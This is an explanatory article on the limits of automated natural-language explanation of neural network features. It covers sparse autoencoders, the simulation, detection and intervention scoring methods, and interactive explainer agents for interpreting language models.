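# Limits of automated natural-language explanation of neural network features

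## What it means for a feature to resist explanation

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the individual parts of another neural network respond to. It usually produces one short description for each part, such as "references to the 1980s", an example from the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). A language model then tests the description by using it to predict where the part is active. For many parts the predictions are poor, and researchers disagree about why. The network may compute things that no short sentence can describe, or the description may have been based on too little text.

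### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that its layers rewrite in turn. In a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Feldhus and Kopf define a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward part. A neuron produces one number for each token, called its activation, and counts as active when that number is positive.

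Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an older vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are hard to describe in one sentence because the patterns they respond to have nothing obvious in common.

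The leading account of this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are rare. For instance, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens for the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, so a neuron that helps represent Arabic can help represent other concepts nearly all the time.

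Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, as a toy calculation in the same work shows. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and its data contain four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings.

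Researchers have responded by looking for better units than neurons. A weighted combination of neurons is a direction in the space of possible activations, and "feature" is the general term for any unit or direction whose strength on a given input can be measured. Most of the features at issue in the debate over hard cases come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands. It has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

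f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

In this formula x is the list of n numbers that the model holds for one token, and f is the list of m feature activations, with m usually much larger than n. Each row of the matrix W detects one feature. The list b holds one offset per feature, c is a learned offset for the input, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features alone:

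x̂ = Df + c

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and each column of the matrix D is the direction that belongs to one feature. The reconstruction is therefore the offset c plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following loss small:

L = average over all x of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ )

‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, which penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bricken and colleagues used an n of 512, values of m from 512 to 131,072, and about 8 billion training examples of x. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simpler version in which D is the transpose of W, so the same direction is used to detect a feature and to reconstruct it.

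This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. It doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that features found this way will also make sense to people. Training produces thousands of features identified only by column number, so a person or an automated system has to work out what each one responds to.

### One description in one pass

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) use an easy case, a feature that responds to words about going back, to illustrate the standard way to label features. They first run the model over 10 million tokens of web text, pass its internal states through the autoencoder and store the activations. They can then retrieve the passages that activate any feature. For this feature, the passages include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

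Next, a language model called the explainer writes the description. It receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage, and has to find what they share. For the example feature, it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these often indicate a return or a reversal.

That sentence then goes to the scorer, a language model that has no access to the feature's activations. The scorer uses the description to sort a mixture of passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not, such as a fragment about frozen pizzas and snacks. The score comes from comparing its answers with the stored activations. An explanation written in one pass from a fixed set of examples, without experiments, is called a single-shot explanation.

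The procedure comes from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then predicted from each explanation how active the neuron would be on each token, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Within months, Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features in small open models, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to features in a one-layer transformer, with Claude as the explainer. The Anthropic team also changed which examples it used, drawing them from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning when one reads only the texts that activate it most.

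Much of this work now runs on Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call it the current standard for labelling SAE features. According to the library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the default command stores activations for 10 million tokens, has a version of Llama 3.1 70B write the explanations, and scores them by asking which passages activate the feature. An optional setting also shows the explainer similar passages that don't activate the feature, which makes it less likely to write a description that fits both kinds. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people browse features and their explanations and test their own sentences.

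### Four ways to get a bad score

A hard feature is one whose single-shot explanation scores badly, whatever the cause. A bad score could have at least four different causes.

A feature may resist explanation because the explainer had too little evidence or too few attempts. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer that sees only examples with "don't" will write a description that is too narrow, and one that overlooks the preceding word will write one that is too broad. The correct description is short and familiar, and a better sample or a second attempt would probably produce it. The passages can also be too short. Paulo and colleagues expect their procedure to miss features that depend on long stretches of text, since each passage holds only 32 tokens.

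A feature can appear to follow no rule and still have a simple one. Bricken and colleagues found three features that respond to base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. One feature preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third had no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This led the researchers to decode its other top examples, which also contained ordinary text, whereas the top examples of the other two features did not. "Base64 strings that encode plain text" describes the third feature well, but this pattern would have been hard to see in the raw strings.

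A feature may also have no short description. When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 work, it warned that neurons may behave in ways that are "impossible to describe succinctly", and gave polysemantic neurons as an example. Sparse autoencoders aim to remove this problem, but a learned feature may still mix several patterns, in which case an accurate description is a list. It may instead be an artifact of the autoencoder's training, and then even a long list might describe nothing that the model uses. Bricken and colleagues set aside a group of features that are active on fewer than one token in a million, because these appeared to be artifacts with no counterpart in the model.

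A third possibility is that the feature tracks one coherent thing for which people have no concept. The same OpenAI announcement raised this separately from polysemantic neurons. Both kinds of feature would be hard to put into words, but a polysemantic feature can in principle be described in existing vocabulary as a list, while a feature outside human concepts would need a new idea. Once people had learned that idea, a single word might be enough to describe the feature. The field's usual vocabulary makes such cases awkward to state, because Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned.

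Finally, a good description may score badly because the measurement is flawed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a description as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a certain concept. A scorer checks something looser: whether another language model can apply the description to a limited set of passages. If that model misreads a correct but intricate description, the score falls even though neither the explainer nor the feature is the problem. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score can also mislead, since it may reflect the scorer's own skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

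Real features do not always fit neatly under one of these headings. EleutherAI reports a feature in a small model that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. The explainer could not describe the feature from examples of its input alone. It succeeded only when given a list of the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next, which were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. The feature promotes gendered pronouns. The ordinary scorer would have trouble even with this correct explanation, because it would have to guess from the preceding text whether the model was about to favor such a pronoun. The feature itself is simple, and the difficulty comes from both the evidence and the measurement.

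The causes matter because they call for different remedies, and only some of them would be limits of interpretability itself. If explainers see too little, more examples and computation should help. If the scorer is unreliable, the remedy is a better test, and some features now counted as hard may already have adequate descriptions. A feature with no short description is a more serious problem, although the cause might still be the autoencoder, which could have divided the model's activity in the wrong places, or the demand for a single sentence. Human understanding would be the obstacle only if a feature lay outside human concepts. OpenAI hopes eventually to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems, and for that purpose it matters greatly whether an unexplained feature needs more computation or is beyond anyone's understanding.

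A low score does not establish that a feature lacks a simple interpretation, even though Paulo and colleagues reasonably expect explanations of such features to score poorly. Cunningham and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when the advantage of their features over those from other methods shrank in the later layers of a model. They suggested that the autoencoder might work less well there, that later features might be more complex or best explained by their effect on the output, and that the explainer might struggle with patterns centered on the next or previous token.

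### Revising a description, with and without experiments

One way to tell a lack of evidence from a deeper obstacle is to have the explainer revise its explanation over several rounds, which is called multi-step explanation. EleutherAI proposed a version without experiments, in which the explainer sees its earlier descriptions, their scores and some further examples, and uses them to try to improve its score. The explainer still does not choose what text it sees.

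In an interactive explanation, the explainer works in several steps, choosing new inputs and seeing how the feature responds. People already do this. One Neuronpedia user tested a neuron with a sentence about the characters "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and "Deckard Cain the Elder" from the game *Diablo*. The neuron responded to "the" in both names, though only very weakly in the second. The user still couldn't explain why "Majora's Mask", Zeus and Obi-Wan activated it about as strongly as anything else.

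Language models can run the same kind of test. In a version OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revised the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent with a wider set of tools. It can write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs that differ in one element, and edge cases meant to disprove its current hypothesis. When one feature seemed to be about the word "video", for example, the agent wrote sentences about music videos, and the results suggested that the feature was actually about recorded evidence.

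An explainer that writes five descriptions and keeps the one with the best score may score higher just because it had five tries, even if it gathered no new information about the feature. To show that experiments caused the improvement, one has to compare an interactive explainer with one that has the same number of attempts but cannot choose its inputs.

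## How simulation and detection score an explanation

A comparison between explainers is only as reliable as the score used to rank their descriptions. The two main tests are simulation and detection, and both give a model the description of a feature. In simulation, which OpenAI used, the model predicts the feature's activation on each token. In detection, which Paulo and colleagues used, it sorts texts by whether they activate the feature. The same description can score well on one test and badly on the other because the tests use different texts and weigh mistakes differently.

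### Simulation

Simulation first converts the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The scorer then receives the description and a text the explainer has not seen, and predicts a number on the same scale for each token.

Each prediction is an average. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so one can look up the probabilities it gives to the numbers 0 to 10, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute the expected value:

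s = Σ k · p(k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 10

If the scorer assigns probabilities of 70% to 0, 20% to 5 and 10% to 10, the predicted activation is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. An uncertain scorer can therefore give an intermediate value instead of guessing.

The faster version of the procedure handles a whole text in one pass. It puts the word "unknown" in place of each activation and reads the scorer's probabilities at those positions. This requires the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which the providers of the best closed models do not release, as Paulo and colleagues point out. Researchers without that access can send a separate request for each token, which costs much more, or use a weaker scorer, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

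The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a, over all tokens i in the test:

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages of the two lists. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation between them. The scale of the predictions has no effect, so a scorer that predicts 2 on every fully active token and 0 elsewhere gets the same score as one that predicts 10 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere.

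Suppose a text has eight tokens and the feature is active on the third and seventh. One description leads the scorer to predict activity on the third token only. Writing 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the average is 0.25 for the true activations and 0.125 for the predictions. The numerator is 0.75 and the two sums under the root are 0.875 and 1.5, so r = 0.75 / √(0.875 × 1.5), or about 0.65. A second description leads the scorer to predict activity on both active tokens and on the fifth, which is inactive. The numerator is now 1.25 and the sums are 1.875 and 1.5, so r is about 0.75.

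Each description produces one mistake, but the second scores higher. The difference comes from recall, the share of active tokens that the description identifies, and precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The first description has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1, while the second has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/3. When activity is rare and either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, so losing half of the recall lowers it more than losing a third of the precision.

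### What the first scores looked like

OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, roughly one in 300. It described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". The vast majority of its explanations scored poorly.

An outside team, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), reported similarly low scores in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. They sampled ten neurons at random from each of the model's 48 layers and had GPT-4 explain them with OpenAI's original prompt. The average simulation score was 0.12, with a version of GPT-3.5 as the scorer.

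Explanations scored poorly partly because they described individual neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, while directions that OpenAI optimized in the same layer to be easier to explain averaged 0.718. OpenAI started from a random direction, generated an explanation for it, adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the scorer's predictions, and repeated the process. The explainer and the scorer worked the same way in both cases, so the gain came from changing what they had to explain.

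People may rate an explanation highly even when its simulation score is low. Five members of the team behind the outside test rated explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, using a scale from 1 to 5 and without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.4, although a larger sample of such neurons averaged only 0.23 in the team's own simulations. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, a simpler prompt raised the average rating from 3.5 to 4.3 but the simulation score only from 0.24 to 0.29. The exact ratings should be read with caution because the raters were the researchers, but a small change in simulation score can evidently accompany a difference that people easily notice.

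### The choice of texts

A correlation score depends on which texts are used to compute it. Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded a feature's activations. They gave GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activations and asked for an explanation. The scorer then predicted activations on ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while the vaguer "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

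The researchers would have preferred to use only random fragments, given enough of them. But most features would never be strongly active in 640 random tokens, and a correlation can't be computed if the activations don't vary. Including the fragments that activate the feature most strongly solves this problem without a much larger sample. It also raises the scores, because large activations are easy to pick out among small ones. When the team repeated the test with random fragments alone, scores fell considerably, though SAE features still did better than the alternatives.

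Even the random fragments were not a fair sample of ordinary text, because the procedure required the feature's activation to vary within each one. This excluded every fragment where the feature was inactive throughout, and those are the texts in which an overly broad description would wrongly predict activation.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, again using the feature for "stop" after words such as "don't". The explanation covered every use of "stop" and still received a high simulation score. It had high recall but low precision, and the low precision went unnoticed because the test texts contained few cases where the explanation would lead the scorer to a wrong prediction.

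The choice of test texts can change the score greatly, even when the description and the feature stay the same. Suppose the test consists of ten 64-token fragments, each containing "don't stop" once and no other "stop". The broad description then leads to perfect predictions and a score of 1. Adding ten fragments with an ordinary "stop", such as "the bus stop", lowers the score to about 0.70. Adding 100 instead lowers it to 0.30. EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall, and this bias comes largely from how the texts are selected.

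Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to get worse as autoencoders grow, because larger ones learn rarer and more specific features. They also found precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the scorer, since a proper estimate requires many texts without the feature. As a first step, they wrote explanations as text patterns instead of sentences, because patterns take little compute to match. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, starts with a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then tests which positions in that ending can be replaced with a blank and turns them into wildcards.

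For one feature, the resulting patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the activations they predicted were almost always right, but they missed nearly half of the actual ones. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. These patterns can't express an idea like "sarcasm", so the second result could mean either that the feature is difficult or that the pattern language is too limited to describe it.

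### Detection and other sorting tests

Paulo and colleagues argue that a good explanation should mainly separate texts that activate a feature from those that don't. An SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it is active at all. One could predict its activity fairly well by guessing zero when the feature should be inactive and its average positive value when it should be active.

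In their detection test, the scorer judges five short texts at a time, in random order. The full test typically has 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. Detection accuracy is the share of correct answers:

accuracy = (activating texts accepted + non-activating texts rejected) / all texts

When the two groups are the same size, this equals balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on the two groups. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

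Detection does not require the scorer to find the active token. Fuzzing adds this requirement by marking certain tokens in each text and asking whether they fit the description. For a description about positions in American football, the scorer should accept a text in which "tight end" is marked and reject one in which "about" is marked. Neuronpedia explains that fuzzing marks random tokens in non-activating texts, in the same proportion as in activating ones.

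Two other tests use a continuous measure in place of yes-or-no answers. In embedding scoring, a small model converts the description and the texts into lists of numbers, and the test measures how similar each text's list is to the description's. In surprisal scoring, a language model reads each text once after the description and once after the filler description "Various unrelated sentences". A useful description should make activating texts easier to predict:

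information value = log p(text | description) − log p(text | filler)

The score for both tests is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating text receives a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

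The tests differ greatly in cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every test except the embedding one. They also compared the tests' scores with one another on 800 explanations and with human ratings on 81 explanations. The agreement figures below are Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the same explanations.

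| Test | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict each token's activation | $3,600 in one pass, $18,700 token by token | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judge the marked tokens | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judge whole texts | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compare text and description | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
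| Surprisal | Measure how predictable the text becomes | not estimated | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing gives the best value on these figures, because it agrees with people slightly better than simulation does and costs less than a fifth as much. It also agrees closely with simulation, which makes sense because both depend on identifying the right tokens. Weak simulators probably cause some of the disagreement among the tests. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator increased the agreement between simulation and every other test.

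The human ratings are a limited standard, however. Raters chose among four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". These options concern how well an explanation fits the text shown, so the ratings probably give little weight to whether it also fits many texts that leave the feature inactive. Better human evidence is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) budgeted about $2.20 in crowd-worker pay for each pair of neuron and explanation, enough for three raters on each of 180 inputs. The expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20 to 25%, and evaluating one explanation for each of 100,000 features at that price would cost $220,000.

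The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another because the tests measure different things. One feature in the Gemma 2 9B model activates on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its description, which refers to verbs linking a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection. The scorer could recognize a suitable verb when it was marked, but so many texts contain such verbs that the description did not help it choose between texts. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. A marked web address is easy to recognize, but simulation required the scorer to work out which parts of the address would activate the feature.

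Embedding scores can fail in a different way. One feature activates on "plus" and similar connecting words. Its description scored 0.73 in simulation but 0.43 by embedding, because a description of logical operators has little in common with a sentence about installation costs "plus" construction. Another description, about movement and direction, scored 0.74 by embedding but 0.04 in simulation. Many of the activating texts mentioned movement, but in simulation the scorer picked the wrong words.

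A fair test also has to include weak activations. Paulo and colleagues' tests use 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. For one feature, an explainer given only the strongest examples described the concept of a buffer, and its description scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. An explainer given examples from the whole range also mentioned words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and its description scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the test had used only the strongest examples, the narrower description would have seemed adequate.

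Descriptions assigned to features at random score about 0.51 in both fuzzing and detection, so a detection score of 0.6 is only about 0.09 above chance. The median for real descriptions of SAE features in Gemma was 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. People who wrote descriptions for 100 features did no better than Llama on these two tests, but their median simulation score was higher (0.36 against 0.29).

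### Rare features in a balanced test

Detection corrects one fault of simulation by including texts that don't activate the feature. But it uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, whereas non-activating texts are far more common in ordinary text. If a description leads the scorer to accept 90% of activating texts and wrongly accept 10% of the others, its balanced accuracy is 0.90, which looks excellent but doesn't reflect how rare activating texts are.

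Now suppose the feature is active in 1% of texts. Among 10,000 texts, 100 activate the feature, and the scorer accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 990 of the other 9,900, or 10%. Only 90 of the 1,080 texts it accepts activate the feature, or about 8%. Paulo and colleagues report that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, and at that rate the share falls below 1%.

The next table compares five descriptions of a feature that is active in 100 of 10,000 texts. The last column gives the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and actual activity across all 10,000 texts.

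| Description | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misses half of the active texts | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Finds all active texts, with 100 false alarms | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Finds all active texts, with 900 false alarms | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Finds 90% of active texts, with false alarms on 10% of the rest | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

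Balanced accuracy barely drops when a description is ten times too broad, but falls sharply when it is too narrow. An explainer trying to maximize this score would therefore benefit from writing broad descriptions. The correlation penalizes the two kinds of error about equally when it is computed on a natural sample of text, so simulation's bias toward recall is not inherent in the formula. AUC also barely penalizes overly broad descriptions because, like balanced accuracy, it compares activating and non-activating texts without regard to how common each kind is.

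A balanced test needs a very large sample to establish precision. A scorer that raises no false alarms on 100 non-activating texts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If a feature is active in 1% of texts and the scorer finds 90% of them, only 23% of its positive answers would be correct at that false-alarm rate.

Randomly chosen texts are also too easy. If a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", a random selection of non-activating texts will probably not contain "stop", so it can't distinguish the exact description from one that only mentions "stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing harder texts, such as those that activate a similar feature of the same autoencoder. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of current explanations did not distinguish between similar features. Harder texts reveal overly broad descriptions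 with fewer examples, but accuracy on them doesn't indicate how a description would perform on ordinary text.

### Texts written from the description

Another approach is to have a language model write new texts from the description and then measure whether they activate the feature. Generative accuracy is the share that do:

generative accuracy = new texts that activate the feature / all new texts

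If 15 of 20 texts generated from a description activate the feature, the description's generative accuracy is 0.75. A method called SASC, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, uses a graded score instead. It subtracts the feature's average activation on unrelated text from its average on the new texts, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the feature's activations. A score of 1 means that the average activation was one standard deviation higher on the new texts than on unrelated text.

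This kind of test can expose a description that is too broad. If a feature requires "don't stop" but the description is only "the word 'stop'", a language model will write about bus stops and stop signs, and few of its texts will activate the feature. A description that is too narrow can still score perfectly. If the feature also responds to "won't stop", texts written from "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" will all activate it, even though the description omits "won't stop". Generative accuracy therefore resembles precision, except that it depends on which texts the language model writes. It complements detection well because detection is more sensitive to what a description leaves out.

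### Activity and causal role

All of these tests measure whether a description predicts when a feature is active. A description can do this perfectly without revealing what the feature contributes to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be signaling that the next word should start with a capital letter or counting sentences. The description "activates on periods" would receive a perfect simulation score in either case.

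OpenAI did develop a score that takes the model's output into account. The procedure replaces a neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions and lets the model continue its computation. As Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, the result is

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the predictions replace the true activations. D(average) measures the change when the neuron's average activation replaces the true activations on every token. A score of 1 means substituting the predictions leaves the output unchanged, and a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than the average activation. Because this score takes a lot of compute, OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

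The ablation score gives more weight to mistakes that affect the output, but it still measures the accuracy of predicted activations. If the predictions for the period neuron were perfect, the output would not change and the score would be 1, but we still would not know whether the neuron was counting sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* proposes a stricter test that treats a description as the claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of a concept. If the claim is true, changing the neuron's activation should change the model's behavior as though the concept in the text had changed. Even the most confident of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates as predictions of activity and little or no causal efficacy. This result shows that a high simulation score is weak evidence about what a unit does. Descriptions of SAE features might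 not fail to the same degree, since the result concerns neurons, many of which are polysemantic.

Intervention scoring, the last of Paulo and colleagues' methods, starts from the effect instead. An explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers amplify a feature, and describes what the feature promotes. The subject model then writes up to eight tokens with the feature amplified and, for comparison, without it. A second language model estimates how probable the description is after each continuation:

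S = average of [ log p(description | amplified text) − log p(description | normal text) ]

A positive score means the amplified text makes the description more likely. The intervention has to be equally strong for all features under comparison, because a strong enough intervention on almost any feature can make the model produce the same words every time, which would be trivial to describe. The researchers therefore adjust each intervention until it changes the model's output probabilities by a fixed amount.

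In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One of them, with a detection score of 0.6, makes the model produce words associated with reputation. As with the feature for gendered pronouns, its effect is much easier to describe than its inputs. The detection score applies to a description of the feature's inputs and the intervention score to a description of its effects, so a good intervention score doesn't improve the description of its inputs. Intervention scores were generally higher near the end of the network and low for nearly all features in the early layers.

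## The view that hard features need experiments and more than one attempt

Many features may be hard to explain only because the explainer sees a fixed set of texts once, writes one description, and never learns whether it holds for other texts. The abstract of *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, states this view most plainly. Earlier studies usually relied on such single-shot explanations, written by people or language models, and the researchers suspect that this lack of interaction makes some features seem uninterpretable.

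### What strongly activating texts leave open

For example, Neuronpedia's method described a feature in Qwen3-4b, a small open model, as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that when a system of language models tested this description on new sentences, the feature responded to the "'t" in "can't" but not at all to "won't" or "don't".

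If the texts with the strongest activations all contained "can't", the broad description was a reasonable guess, because every "can't" is a negative contraction. But those texts would fit other descriptions equally well. The table shows what four possible descriptions predict for four words.

| The feature responds to | can't | won't | cannot | it's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "can't" | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
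| Negative contractions | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Ways of saying that one is unable | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| All contractions | active | active | inactive | active |

All four predict the same result for "can't", so more sentences with that word won't tell them apart. If a sentence with "won't" leaves the feature inactive, that one result eliminates two of the four, and a sentence with "cannot" decides between the remaining two. Bayes' rule expresses the same point. For two descriptions A and B,

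P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [ P(A) / P(B) ] × [ P(result | A) / P(result | B) ]

The last ratio is 1 whenever both descriptions predict the result equally well, so the test does not favor either one. Only a text for which the descriptions make different predictions can help distinguish them.

This argument has a gap, because the way examples are chosen can carry information. Suppose "can't" makes up one in six negative contractions, and a feature responds equally to all of them. Ten of its activating texts drawn at random would all contain "can't" only about once in 60 million tries. Ten random texts with "can't" would therefore nearly rule out the broad description without any experiment. The ten texts with the strongest activations don't allow this inference, because a feature could respond to every negative contraction but most strongly to "can't".

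Drawing examples from the whole range of activation strengths, as Paulo and colleagues do, therefore solves part of the problem. Including the weaker activations can make a large difference, because Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations often suggest a coherent pattern, while the lower ranges, which contain more than 98% of all activations, look much noisier.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a description as the claim that a feature activates on all and only the texts that fit it. Under that reading, a sample of activating texts tests only half of the claim, even if it includes texts of every activation strength. The sample can show that the feature also activates on texts that don't fit the description, but not that the description is too broad, because texts that fit it without activating the feature are never sampled.

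Random non-activating texts seldom include one on which two descriptions of a feature disagree. If the descriptions disagree on one text in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of including one, whereas an explainer that can write its own test needs only one sentence.

An explainer can also find counterexamples by searching stored texts. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also found that explanations tend to be too broad. They looked for sentences that resemble activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and these proved more effective at falsifying explanations. Such a search could supply many of the counterexamples that an experiment would. The advantage of writing new sentences is that the explainer can change one word and keep the rest, or try a combination that the stored texts don't contain.

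### Letting the explainer run tests

The idea dates from the start of automated explanation with GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI listed revising explanations with counterexamples as one of three ways to improve its scores, though its announcement gives no figure for the gain. The other two were using a larger model as the explainer and changing the activation function of the model under study. The announcement also describes a more ambitious goal, in which models would form, test and refine hypotheses as an interpretability researcher does. The interest in counterexamples fits the team's observation that explanations were overly broad, which Leo Gao was the first to notice, according to OpenAI's list of contributions.

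To test whether language models can learn from their own experiments, researchers need cases where the right answer is already known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions built for this purpose. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. Others measure how closely a word is associated with a topic such as plants and botany, and some imitate a polysemantic neuron by measuring association with either of two unrelated topics. An agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own actions over several steps, picks inputs for a function, sees the outputs and revises its hypothesis until it can describe the function.

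The agents outperformed methods that worked from a fixed set of inputs and outputs, but the best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behavior but miss local details, such as a region where the rule changes.

The researchers wrote the functions themselves, so most of them have a short correct description, but the agent still missed it in these cases. A real feature that an experimenting explainer fails to describe may therefore still be simple. The 48% figure also comes from 2023 models and probably understates what current ones could do.

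Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, applied the approach to real neurons in vision models. They criticized existing automated methods because these produce hypotheses in one shot, examine a limited set of inputs and often lack precision. Their system, MAIA, can look up the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a written prompt, and edit an image to change one element. Editing lets it check whether an object that appears in all the top images is necessary for the response.

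The researchers compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier captioning system that describes a neuron in one step, and with human experts who had the same tools. According to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts for each description that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones, for a total of 42 prompts across the three descriptions. Another instance of GPT-4 then read each description and chose, from all 42, the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. If the description is good, the first seven should produce high activations and the other seven low ones.

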